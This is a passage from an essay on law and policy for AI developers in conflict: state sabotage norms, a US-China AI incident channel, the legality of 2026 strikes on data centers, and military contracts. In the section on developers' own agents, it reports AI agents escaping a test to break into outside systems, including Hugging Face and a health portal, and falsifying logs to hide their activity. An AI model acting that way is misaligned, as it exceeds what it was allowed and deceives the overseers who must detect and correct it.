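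A ban that covered **only physical or irreversible damage** would be easier to apply. An agency could interrupt a training run, but it could not wreck power transformers or erase every copy of a model. But reversible attacks cause little delay. In the example, B must take more than three months off A's lead. That would require at least 46 two-day shutdowns like the cooling attack described earlier, and A's engineers would surely fix the weakness after the first few. Temporary attacks could still serve as warnings. They can also do permanent harm to people, for instance when a hospital's AI service misses an urgent scan, so this ban would have to protect public services completely.

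The most workable compromise would combine that protection with a ban on irreversible damage everywhere else. States could still interrupt a rival's training run to show alarm, without harming patients or bank customers. However, a government that believed a rival was weeks away from dominance would probably break the rule.

Mazarr would abandon the threat. He proposes that the United States and China make "formal commitments not to preempt the other's AI progress", which is close to a two-country version of the norm. Because the two governments trust each other so little, he doesn't expect promises alone to be enough. He would back them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI, and protection against attack, including hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also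 proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, as a way to deter conflict.

Mazarr's measures partly work against one another, because each government would hide its own projects while trying to learn as much as possible about its rival's. His plan also depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. Suppose country A leads country B by nine months. If A needs a two-year lead to dominate B, sabotage isn't worthwhile and B can safely promise restraint. If A needs only six months, B could lose its independence by keeping that promise. The choice between MAIM and a broad norm depends more on how long a lead A would need than on the wording of any exception.

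### When a developer's own agents cause the harm

A foreign government may also want to disrupt a developer because the developer's AI is attacking that government. In summer 2026, OpenAI models broke into outside companies' systems while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that OpenAI had tried to confine the models and did not intend the attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents got into Hugging Face, the model repository, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

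If an agent is still inside such a portal and Australian officials trace it to servers in the United States, they can block its connection or take the portal offline, since those steps affect only their own systems. Breaking into the American servers to stop the agent is harder to justify. A state may take countermeasures only against another state that has broken international law, and a company's accident is not normally an act of its government. The United States might be responsible if it had directed the agent. It might also be responsible if it knew about the attack and did nothing, on the view that states have a binding duty of diligence.

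Australia could instead plead necessity, whatever the United States had done, but breaking in would have to be the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. An agent shutting down hospitals might meet that test if neither the company nor the US government responded, but an agent copying records probably would not if the developer's security team was answering the phone.

Unlike a hostile intelligence service, the developer of a runaway AI agent usually wants to stop the agent's attack, and it can do so faster than a foreign government can break in. A norm protecting developers could therefore require the victim to contact the developer and its government first, and require both to respond quickly. If serious harm continued, the norm could let the victim disrupt the agent temporarily, but not alter the model, copy its weights or shut down the service for other customers. The victim should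 also have to disclose its evidence afterward, because otherwise a government could invent a runaway agent as an excuse to enter a rival's data center.

The legal position changes if the agent is working for a government. Just Security describes a US presidential memorandum that creates a program in which private companies conduct cyber operations, under federal control, against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. If an agent in that program disabled a foreign hospital by mistake, the US government could hardly call it a private accident, and the hospital's country might be entitled to take countermeasures. At first, however, that country might not know whether the cause was a company's mistake, a government operation that had gone wrong or a deliberate attack.

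### The US-China incident channel

A direct line between governments could help a victim of sabotage find out what happened. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two countries announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' texts. The American text calls the channel a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Neither quoted passage defines an incident or promises restraint in cyber operations.

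Officials' remarks suggest they were thinking of accidents and criminals. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that an autonomous agent could trigger a call by gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA she would also include deliberate attacks that use AI. Covert sabotage of a training run might not use AI, and the government behind it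 would have little reason to report it.

Triolo has also suggested using the talks to define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think that is too ambitious for now. They want technical experts to compare ways of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining or trying to agree on "shared norms". They point to a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where the United States sent mainly technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. A modest start may be realistic, but it would postpone discussion of sabotage.

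By 11 November 2026, Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted him as saying that the countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious AI incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. But the talks planned for November had not yet taken place on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

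## When a data center becomes a lawful target in war

The law of armed conflict determines which data centers governments may attack during a war. The first real cases came from the war that began in Iran in February 2026. The best-documented strikes used drones and missiles, but the same law limits what military hackers may do to an AI developer.

### The 2026 strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Soon after, a drone that landed near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

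AWS divides each region into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. According to Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure*, the strikes significantly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates, and the extra traffic strained the third. Customers lost access to banking apps, the taxi and delivery service Careem, and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay.

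On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere using backups or surviving copies. AWS also said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, and promised those customers an update in early 2027 (BOL News, *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*).

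Iranian missiles struck Bahrain again on 1 April, hitting the headquarters of the telecommunications company Batelco, which housed AWS equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). The next day Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but the Dubai government's media office called the report false (China Daily, 2026). On 21 July the Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Satellite images showed extensive damage at the AWS site, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report reprinted by Egypt Independent.

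Iranian state television said the March strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt. The Intercept's English version of the statement has "highlight" instead of "identify".

UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) found no public information in April that would establish whether any army was using the Gulf data centers. The US military relies on Amazon's cloud, but its rules generally keep government data in the United States or on its own bases unless an official approves an exception. Klonowska and Schmitt think any military use there was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, because nearby servers respond faster.

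The strikes on Iranian data centers are harder to reconstruct. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites the nonprofit Holistic Resilience as saying that American and Israeli forces hit at least two in Tehran. On 11 March a strike hit a building linked to Bank Sepah, a large public bank. W.Media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) calls the building a data center, while ARY News' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) calls it an administrative building. According to W.Media, the bank reportedly pays the salaries of soldiers and Revolutionary Guards.

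The clearest case involving AI is the computing center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said an American-Israeli airstrike on 6 April destroyed servers and decades of research data. The university's president said its AI center had spent two years training models in Persian and served hundreds of Iranian companies, and later put the university's wartime losses at about $53 million, according to Al Jazeera.

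### What makes a data center a military objective

The standard definition comes from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but Klonowska and Schmitt regard the definition as universally accepted. It binds all three states as customary law, regardless of who started the war.

Under the definition, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either requirement is a civilian object.

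For a commercial data center, the first part usually depends on its use (what the armed forces do there now) or its purpose (what they plan to do there). Storing intelligence, planning operations or running a military AI system would qualify. Storing personnel files on civilian park rangers would not, even if an army agency employed them.

A data center can be a lawful target only if that particular building serves the military, so its owner's contract with an army is not enough. Iran ignored this distinction in its threats. In March its Revolutionary Guards named 29 offices and data centers of companies including Nvidia, IBM and Google, and later threatened 18 mostly American firms, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* (2026). A list of companies with American or Israeli military customers does not show whether any particular site served the military.

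The contribution must also be real, but lawyers disagree about how closely it must be connected to the fighting. The US Defense Department's manual says it need not be "direct" or "proximate", while a study group of the International Law Association calls for a proximate connection. The difference could decide the Bank Sepah case. Paying soldiers helps an army, so the American wording might cover a payroll computer, but the study group's probably would not.

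The second part of the definition rules out attacks that offer only a speculative benefit. Cloud companies keep copies of data at several sites, so destroying one may hardly slow an army down. Klonowska and Schmitt think such a strike usually still offers a definite advantage, though a smaller one. UNIDIR says that lawyers must assess the advantage without considering backups. That is hard to reconcile with the phrase "in the circumstances ruling at the time", since a working backup is one of those circumstances. If an army could switch to another site in seconds, the attacker would gain very little.

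### Past work, future plans and doubt

Whether a data center used to train AI models is a lawful target can depend on how it is being used when it is attacked. The Intercept points to an Amazon data center in Indiana whose 500,000 chips helped build Claude, a model that American forces reportedly used to speed up airstrikes on Iran. Having trained the model does not make the site a target. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that the site could become targetable if the developer were using it to fine-tune the model for military operations at the time of the attack.

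A commercial training run is a harder case because the military might adopt the finished model. If an army has ordered the model and plans to run it on the same cluster, the cluster has a military purpose. If the developer only hopes for defense customers, the military use is speculative and the cluster remains civilian. If possible military use were enough, almost every frontier developer's cluster would be a target, since any capable model could be useful to an army.

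An attacker rarely knows exactly what a data center does. Under the prevailing rule, it must presume the site is civilian unless the available information shows otherwise. Some uncertainty is inevitable in war, and the law doesn't set a percentage for how certain the attacker must be. Klonowska and Schmitt would weigh the target's value, the attack's chance of success, the attacker's uncertainty, and the harm to civilians if the attacker were wrong.

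This is why the wording of Iran's announcement matters. If Iran bombed the sites to identify their role, it attacked before it knew whether they were military objectives. It needed that information first, and a fire that destroys the servers is unlikely to provide it. If Iran only wanted to highlight a role it already knew about, the attack could be lawful. But Iran would need evidence about those particular buildings, and a military advantage beyond publicity.

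The Guards gave two reasons for the July strike. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) reports that they called it a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant. Egypt Independent reports that they also said Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence. The intelligence work could make the data center a military objective if Amazon did it at that site, but retaliation does not turn a civilian building into one.

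Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude that the March strikes were probably war crimes, because they found no sign that the sites had a military use. Klonowska and Schmitt say that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that public information does not show whether they did. Klonowska and Schmitt's caution is better supported, since Iran may have had intelligence that it did not publish, though its public explanation makes its case look weak.

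The same standard applies to the strike on Sharif. Israel said it would attack alleged military infrastructure within Iranian academic institutions (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026). Several countries had sanctioned the university over alleged work on ballistic missiles (Arab Times, 2026). A student who worked at the AI center told Hearst (2026) that it had no military connection (*How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*). The sanctions are a reason to investigate the university, but they do not show that its computing center was helping the armed forces in April.

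### When soldiers and civilians share the servers

If an army uses part of a data center in a way that meets both parts of the test, most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective. The attacker must still obey the rule of proportionality, which bans excessive harm to civilians and civilian objects. It must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm.

Governments and lawyers disagree about whether the civilian servers inside the building count as civilian objects under these rules. The United States and Israel hold that they do not, at least when an attacker cannot hit one part of the building without damaging the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, holds that they do, and that the attacker must therefore weigh the loss of those servers and look for ways to spare them.

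Suppose a commercial data center has 1,000 racks of servers. An army rents 40 of them to run a model that finds vehicles in drone footage. The other 960 serve banks and 30 hospitals that use AI to flag urgent scans. The army's enemy is considering a missile strike that would burn the building down at night, when nobody is inside.

Each hospital submits 40 scans a day, and 2 percent of them are urgent, so the hospitals together submit 24 urgent scans a day. The hospitals would need five days to move to another provider, so 120 urgent scans would go unflagged. If one in 40 of those delays proved fatal, three patients would die.

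| Question | United States and Israel | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Is the building a military objective? | Yes, although the army uses only 4 percent of it | Yes |
| Does the loss of the 960 civilian racks count? | No | Yes |
| Do the three expected deaths count? | Yes, if the attacker could foresee them | Yes, if the attacker could foresee them |
| Does the interruption of banking count? | Not if it is only an inconvenience | Not if it is only an inconvenience |
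| Must the attacker look for a way to spare the civilian racks? | No, but it must look for ways to spare the patients | Yes |

If the army can switch to a backup site within an hour, the attacker gains at most an hour without enemy drone analysis. On either view, three expected deaths would be very hard to justify for that. If the army has no backup and is about to launch an offensive, the strike might deprive it of the analysis for weeks, and an American or Israeli lawyer could well approve it. A lawyer who follows the ICRC would add the 960 racks to the harm but might still approve, because there is no formula for weighing harm to servers and patients against military advantage.

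The two views differ more when no lives depend on the building. If an AI developer were using the 960 racks to train a commercial model, the strike would destroy expensive chips and perhaps the model. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker would have almost nothing to weigh against the military advantage. On the ICRC's view, it would have to count the damage to every civilian rack. A developer that lets an army use a small part of its training cluster therefore takes a greater risk if the enemy follows the American and Israeli view.

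Moffet and Travers are stricter than the ICRC. They argue that bombing a mostly civilian data center to destroy a few military servers may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers unless they are housed separately. If so, the strike in the example could be unlawful however much it helped the attacker. But most lawyers treat the building as a single target, so they would reject this argument.

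The rules on proportionality and precautions cover only harm that the attacker could foresee, and cloud companies seldom reveal which customers use which building. That secrecy should help protect a data center by making military use harder to establish, but it also lets an attacker say that it did not know hospitals relied on the site. The government of the country where the data center stands could remove that excuse by telling the warring parties which sites support medical care.

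### When the weapon is a cyber operation

Most of the rules on targeting apply only to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as an act of violence against the adversary. A missile strike always qualifies. According to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill someone, or to damage or destroy an object.

States and legal experts disagree about whether an operation that stops a computer from working without breaking it counts as an attack. Most of the manual's experts would count it if the repair requires new physical parts. The ICRC considers disabling a computer or network an attack even if nothing breaks. Israel takes the narrowest position, counting an operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage.

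Applied to operations against AI developers, the Israeli and ICRC definitions lead to these results.

| Operation | Israel's definition | ICRC's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Stopping a training run for two days without damage | Not an attack | Attack |
| Deleting every saved copy of a model | Not an attack | Probably an attack |
| Overheating chips until they fail | Attack | Attack |
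| Corrupting a medical model so that it harms patients | Attack | Attack |

Under the narrow definition, a warring state could take a purely civilian chatbot offline for a week without breaking the rule against attacking civilian objects. It would still have to take constant care to spare civilians in all its military operations, and hospitals would still have special protection. But constant care is a vaguer duty than a ban, so AI developers have more to gain from the ICRC's definition than from almost any other change in the wartime rules.

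The rule that protects civilian objects applies to deleting a model only if data counts as an object. Most of the Tallinn experts held that data is intangible and therefore not an object. Israel agrees, while France regards civilian data such as bank and medical records as protected.

If hackers erased the finished model weights from the earlier ten-week training example, along with every backup, repeating the run would cost $336 million, even though every chip would still work. A rule that protects a $20,000 server but not the model stored on it is therefore hard to defend.

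However, treating data as an object would not always help the developer. Military data could then itself be a military objective, as UNIDIR points out, and an enemy might destroy the servers that hold it. If an army used its own copy of a commercial model to choose targets, the enemy could lawfully try to delete that copy. The copies that serve the public would remain civilian unless the army used them too.

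Military hackers can also help their own side obey the rule on doubt. The law of armed conflict does not prohibit spying, so an army that is unsure what a data center does may break into its network to find out. If the data center hosts only shopping sites, the army must not attack it. A peacetime ban that covered sabotage but not spying would leave this option open, whereas the African Union's rule against all unauthorized access would make such intrusions harder to prepare.

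In an example from Klonowska and Schmitt, the ICRC's view may require an attacker to disable the military servers by hacking instead of bombing the building, if hacking is feasible and achieves the same military advantage. On the American and Israeli view, the attacker has no duty to hack just to save the civilian racks, but it may have to do so to save the patients.

If the attacker's hackers in the example already have access to the 40 racks and can keep the drone model offline for the length of the offensive, burning down the building would be difficult to justify. But if they need three months to get in and the offensive starts tomorrow, hacking is not feasible. Hacking, the milder option, often depends on access that an agency gained in peacetime, which a complete ban on pre-positioning would forbid.

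A cyber operation is not always the more precise choice, though. If the army and the hospitals log in through the same account system, disabling that system would cut off both. Under Rule 112 of the Tallinn Manual, as Moffet and Travers describe it, hackers may not disable a mostly civilian data center to reach the military servers inside if they could use a more focused method.

### Taking data centers off the list of targets

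SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, argues that data centers "should not be considered lawful targets" under the law of armed conflict. It compares them to power grids and sewage systems, and warns that an outage could cause fatal mistakes in hospitals that lose patient records. It also calls for governments and data center operators to keep military and civilian work separate, so that data centers do not become lawful targets.

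The second demand implies that military use can make a data center a lawful target under existing law. A new law that exempted all data centers would also protect sites that only an army uses. Microsoft, for instance, reserves two cloud regions for the US Defense Department, with data centers in Iowa and Virginia. A government at war is unlikely to spare its enemy's command computers just because they are in a data center, and a rule requiring it to do so would encourage armies to move more of their work into data centers.

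An exemption for data centers that do no military work would be more realistic. Existing law forbids attacks on them, so the exemption would mainly help by making civilian sites easier to recognize. It could also help attackers apply the rules on proportionality and precautions, because they would know which sites to avoid damaging when they struck something nearby.

Warring states already have a duty to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, as far as feasible. Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to do this with data centers. An army can avoid commercial sites that serve civilians, as South Korea did by building its own defense data center. It can rent separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon makes for the US military. If it must share buildings with civilian users, it can avoid those that support hospitals and banks.

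Moffet and Travers think the law already requires physical separation. UNIDIR treats that as an open question, and governments can use the word "feasible" to justify refusing. Israel argues that large technology companies offer computing power and storage that its own data centers cannot match. A government in that position can say that separation would put it at too great a disadvantage on the battlefield, at least until companies build enough dedicated sites.

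Separation would also be hard to prove. A cloud company can move a program from one building to another in minutes. Even providers may not know what their infrastructure supports, León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept. An enemy would therefore have little reason to trust a label marking a site as civilian. Outside auditors could check which customers have access to a site, but armies would have to let them confirm that no secret work was running there.

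Hosting servers could also draw a neutral country into a war. UNIDIR warns that an army can run its systems on data centers in neutral states, which might tempt its enemy to strike there and widen the conflict. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain started a separate armed conflict between Iran and each country. A neutral government that hosts frontier developers therefore has its own reason to keep foreign armies' work off the developers' servers, even if the developers would profit from it.

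## What military contracts change for AI developers

The leading American frontier developers have taken on the kind of military work that a cautious neutral government might want to keep off its territory. Whether a developer's buildings, copies of its models or employees are lawful targets in war depends on whether each one is helping an army fight. A defense contract alone does not make the developer a lawful target, since the contract may involve no such help, and an army can use a company's model without one.

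### Developers with military customers

In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. A month later it awarded contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department wanted prototypes for combat and office work. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff could use Google's Gemini for unclassified tasks such as drafting documents.

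At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced a more sensitive arrangement to run its models on the department's classified networks. OpenAI said the models would run in the cloud and that security-cleared OpenAI employees would stay involved. It also said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral, under which the models run on infrastructure that France controls. In China, army units issued tenders in 2025 for systems built on DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military supplier can build on them without asking DeepSeek.

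In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built from Llama, an open-weight model developed by the American company Meta. Meta's license prohibited military use.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's models were in classified US systems before the company's dispute with the Pentagon. US forces reportedly used them in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of Al Jazeera and Reuters reports.

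The Pentagon then sought access to Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The designation barred Anthropic's products from defense contracts.

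Hegseth used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

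The two statutes define the risk differently. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the statute in the California case covers compromise by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court therefore did not require hostile intent.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court's majority pointed to a case in which Claude would not help researchers at one agency, and to Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would breach its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it.

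An enemy of the United States could use that reasoning to argue that a company able to change a military model is part of the military's capability. This would be a poor argument for attacking the whole company, because the ability to send an update is not a military use, but a better one for attacking the servers that deliver updates to a targeting system during a war.

The upheld designation remains in force. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

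On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview and cites CNBC's report that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Iranian planners would have been wrong to conclude from the supply chain risk designation that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude in the war.

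The military also did not need to deal with Anthropic directly. The chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company, confirmed that Claude ran inside its systems during the war, according to an analysis by Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon of Newcastle University, *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Anyone using a list of an army's contracts to identify the developers that support it could easily miss such an arrangement.

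### What turns commercial work into military use

The test for a military objective applies to facilities, and a separate, stricter test applies to staff. An enemy may therefore sometimes lawfully attack a building whose engineers remain protected civilians. The table applies both tests to a developer in a country at war.

| What the developer does | May the enemy attack the facility? | May the enemy attack the staff directly? |
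|---|---|---|
| Trained a general model before the war that an army now runs elsewhere | Not for that reason | No |
| Supplies software for military medical care or for managing detainees | No | No |
| Runs a model that finds targets in drone footage | Yes, at the site that runs it | Only those helping with particular operations, while they do so |
| Retrains a model during the war for current operations | Probably, while the retraining continues | Disputed |
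| Hosts civilian and military users on the same servers | Yes, if the military work meets the test | Not for hosting alone |

Past training does not make a site a lawful target, because no military work remains there for an attack to stop. Destroying the chips that trained a model will not remove the copy an army already has in its command post. But if the army relies on the same cluster for a new version every month, the enemy can point to planned military use to justify an attack.

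If engineers spend a week retraining a model to recognize one type of missile launcher for an air campaign, their cluster is contributing to the fighting during that week. Stopping the work could deprive the air force of a tool it needs. An attack on the cluster would achieve much less once the finished model has moved to a military server.

The purpose of the work also affects whether a contract makes a company's property a military objective. *The Business of Battle* (Horowitz, 2024), by a lawyer at the ICRC, cites support for military medical services and the management of detainees as examples of work that does not. A general contract to supply a chatbot is harder to classify, because officers may use it both to write training manuals and to choose bombing targets.

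### Whether weights or a model service can be a target

The legal status of model weights also depends on whether data counts as an object, which is disputed. According to Horowitz, several states agree with the ICRC that civilian data should have the same protection as civilian objects. If they are right, an attacker must classify weights as civilian or military before deleting them.

The developer's master copy of the model weights is more exposed than the copies that serve the public. If the army can download a replacement from the developer within an hour, deleting the army's own copy achieves little, so the enemy could argue that it needs to delete the master copy too. The developer could weaken that argument by giving the army its own backup and ending the army's access to the master copy.

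A model service has no separate legal status, so lawyers would look at the servers, software and accounts that provide it. Suppose 200 servers answer 10 million requests a day, 50,000 each, and 100,000 of those requests come from an army that uses the service to help choose targets. If the software spreads requests evenly, every server handles about 500 military requests, and an enemy could claim that all 200 are in military use. If the developer sends the army's requests to two dedicated servers, the other 198 do only civilian work.

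Even in the shared system, disabling one server would accomplish nothing, because the others would take over. To cut off the army, the attacker would have to stop all 200 servers, which would also stop 9.9 million civilian requests a day. Blocking the army's account could have the same military effect with almost no harm to other users. If the attacker can block the account, the duty to take feasible precautions makes shutting down the whole service very hard to justify.

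### When employees lose their protection

A developer's employees are civilians, and an enemy may attack them directly only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC proposed a three-part test for this in 2009:

- the act is likely to harm an enemy's military operations, or to kill, injure or damage people or objects that the law protects;
- the act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a military operation that does;
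- the act is specifically designed to help one side in the conflict and hurt the other.

Most arguments about AI workers concern direct causation. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act must cause the harm in a single causal step. Identifying a target for an attacking force or sending it tactical intelligence meets this test. Research and design usually do not, because they only build up an army's general capacity.

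Keskin Kalyon applies the test to Palantir, where some engineers work closely with clients to set up and adjust its software. She thinks an engineer who helps operate a targeting system in the campaign against Iran may be taking a direct part in hostilities, even without knowing when or where the strikes will happen. The company's human resources staff and the engineers who work on its general AI infrastructure would not be.

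Her reading is broad in that it links the engineer to a whole campaign rather than a particular strike. An AI system may run throughout a campaign that lasts months, and under her reading an engineer who keeps it working could be a target for much of that time. A narrower reading would require a link to a specific operation, such as adjusting the model overnight to find the launchers that aircraft would bomb in the morning.

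The military law scholar Michael Schmitt would judge whether specialists are lawful targets by how critical their work is to the use of force. He argued on this basis that Iranian nuclear scientists might have been lawful targets in 2025. His approach could also make leading AI researchers lawful targets because their skills are hard to replace. Most lawyers reject it, and Keskin Kalyon warns that it would let attackers target almost any specialist whose company was vital to an army.

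Hickey, Glick and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, warn in *In the Line of Fire* (2026) that an aggressive adversary could make a similar claim about employees who refine models for identifying military targets. The lawyers do not endorse the claim. The OpenAI employees who stay involved in classified work would be at greater risk if they helped analysts find particular targets than if they only checked that the service was running.

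In the ICRC's view, someone who is totally unaware of the military effect of their work does not lose protection. A technician who maintains 200 shared servers may not know which requests come from an army, so secrecy can help preserve the technician's protection. It does not protect the building, because a building's status depends on what happens there, regardless of what the staff know.

Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose protection from attack only "for such time" as they do so. In the ICRC's view, an engineer who spends two hours helping to direct a strike regains protection afterward. Some states object that this lets civilians repeatedly join the fighting and regain protection each time. An attacker that is unsure whether an employee is taking part must treat the employee as protected.

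Company security teams are another hard case. Horowitz says employees who stop an unlawful cyberattack on civilian infrastructure are not taking a direct part in hostilities, even if their work hinders the enemy's military. However, he accepts that cyber defense could count as direct participation in exceptional cases. An example might be a team that protects servers directing an air campaign, because the enemy's attempt to disable them could be lawful.

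### Iran's threats against companies and their staff

On 31 March 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards called American technology and AI companies "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". They named 18 companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel, the cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the bank JP Morgan, Palantir, Boeing and the Emirati AI company G42. According to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, the Guards said they would attack one of these companies' facilities for every assassination in Iran.

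The Guards told employees to leave their workplaces immediately and urged people living within a kilometer to evacuate. Quartz took the warning to mean that the targets were facilities in the Middle East. Intel said it was taking steps to protect its workers there, according to News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google*.

The list was a poor guide to which companies were in danger. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on it, although both had worked for the US military. Amazon was not on it either, but Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain the next day. Exame's *Ataque iraniano atinge operações da Oracle e Amazon em Dubai* (2026) says this left Iran's criteria for choosing targets unclear.

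A company's place on the list does not make its office a lawful target, and neither does Iran's wish to punish assassinations. Warning civilians is a proper precaution before an attack on a lawful target, but a warning does not change the status of the office, and an employee who ignores it does not lose civilian protection.

In November, Mohsen Rezaei, head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, renewed Iran's threats, telling CNN that if the war resumed, Iran would hit data centers that American companies are building in the Middle East. He said this would cause a financial crisis worse than the one in 1929, according to i24NEWS's *Iran threatens to target US companies’ data centers if war resumes* (2026). The projects at risk include a ten-square-mile AI campus that OpenAI is building in the United Arab Emirates.

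Rezaei's economic reasoning is weaker than the claim about targeting, because most lawyers do not regard damage to an enemy's economy as a military advantage. But it would be awkward for the United States to object, because its own military manual accepts attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's ability to fight. Iran could try to use that argument against American data centers, though it would still have to show that an unfinished site in the Gulf was sustaining the American war effort.

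Rezaei also gave no evidence that Iran could cause such a crisis. Stephen N R points out in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* that the United States is expected to have about half of the global data center market by 2030, so the industry does not depend on the Gulf. A strike could still seriously harm the people who work at one of these sites or rely on it.

### What developers can do

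Separating military systems from civilian ones gives the most protection, because it changes the facts an attacker must base its decision on. A developer could keep an army's copy of a model on government servers and the public's copies elsewhere. Hickey and colleagues caution that many companies may be unable to separate the two at present, especially when a government buys the same commercial product as everyone else.

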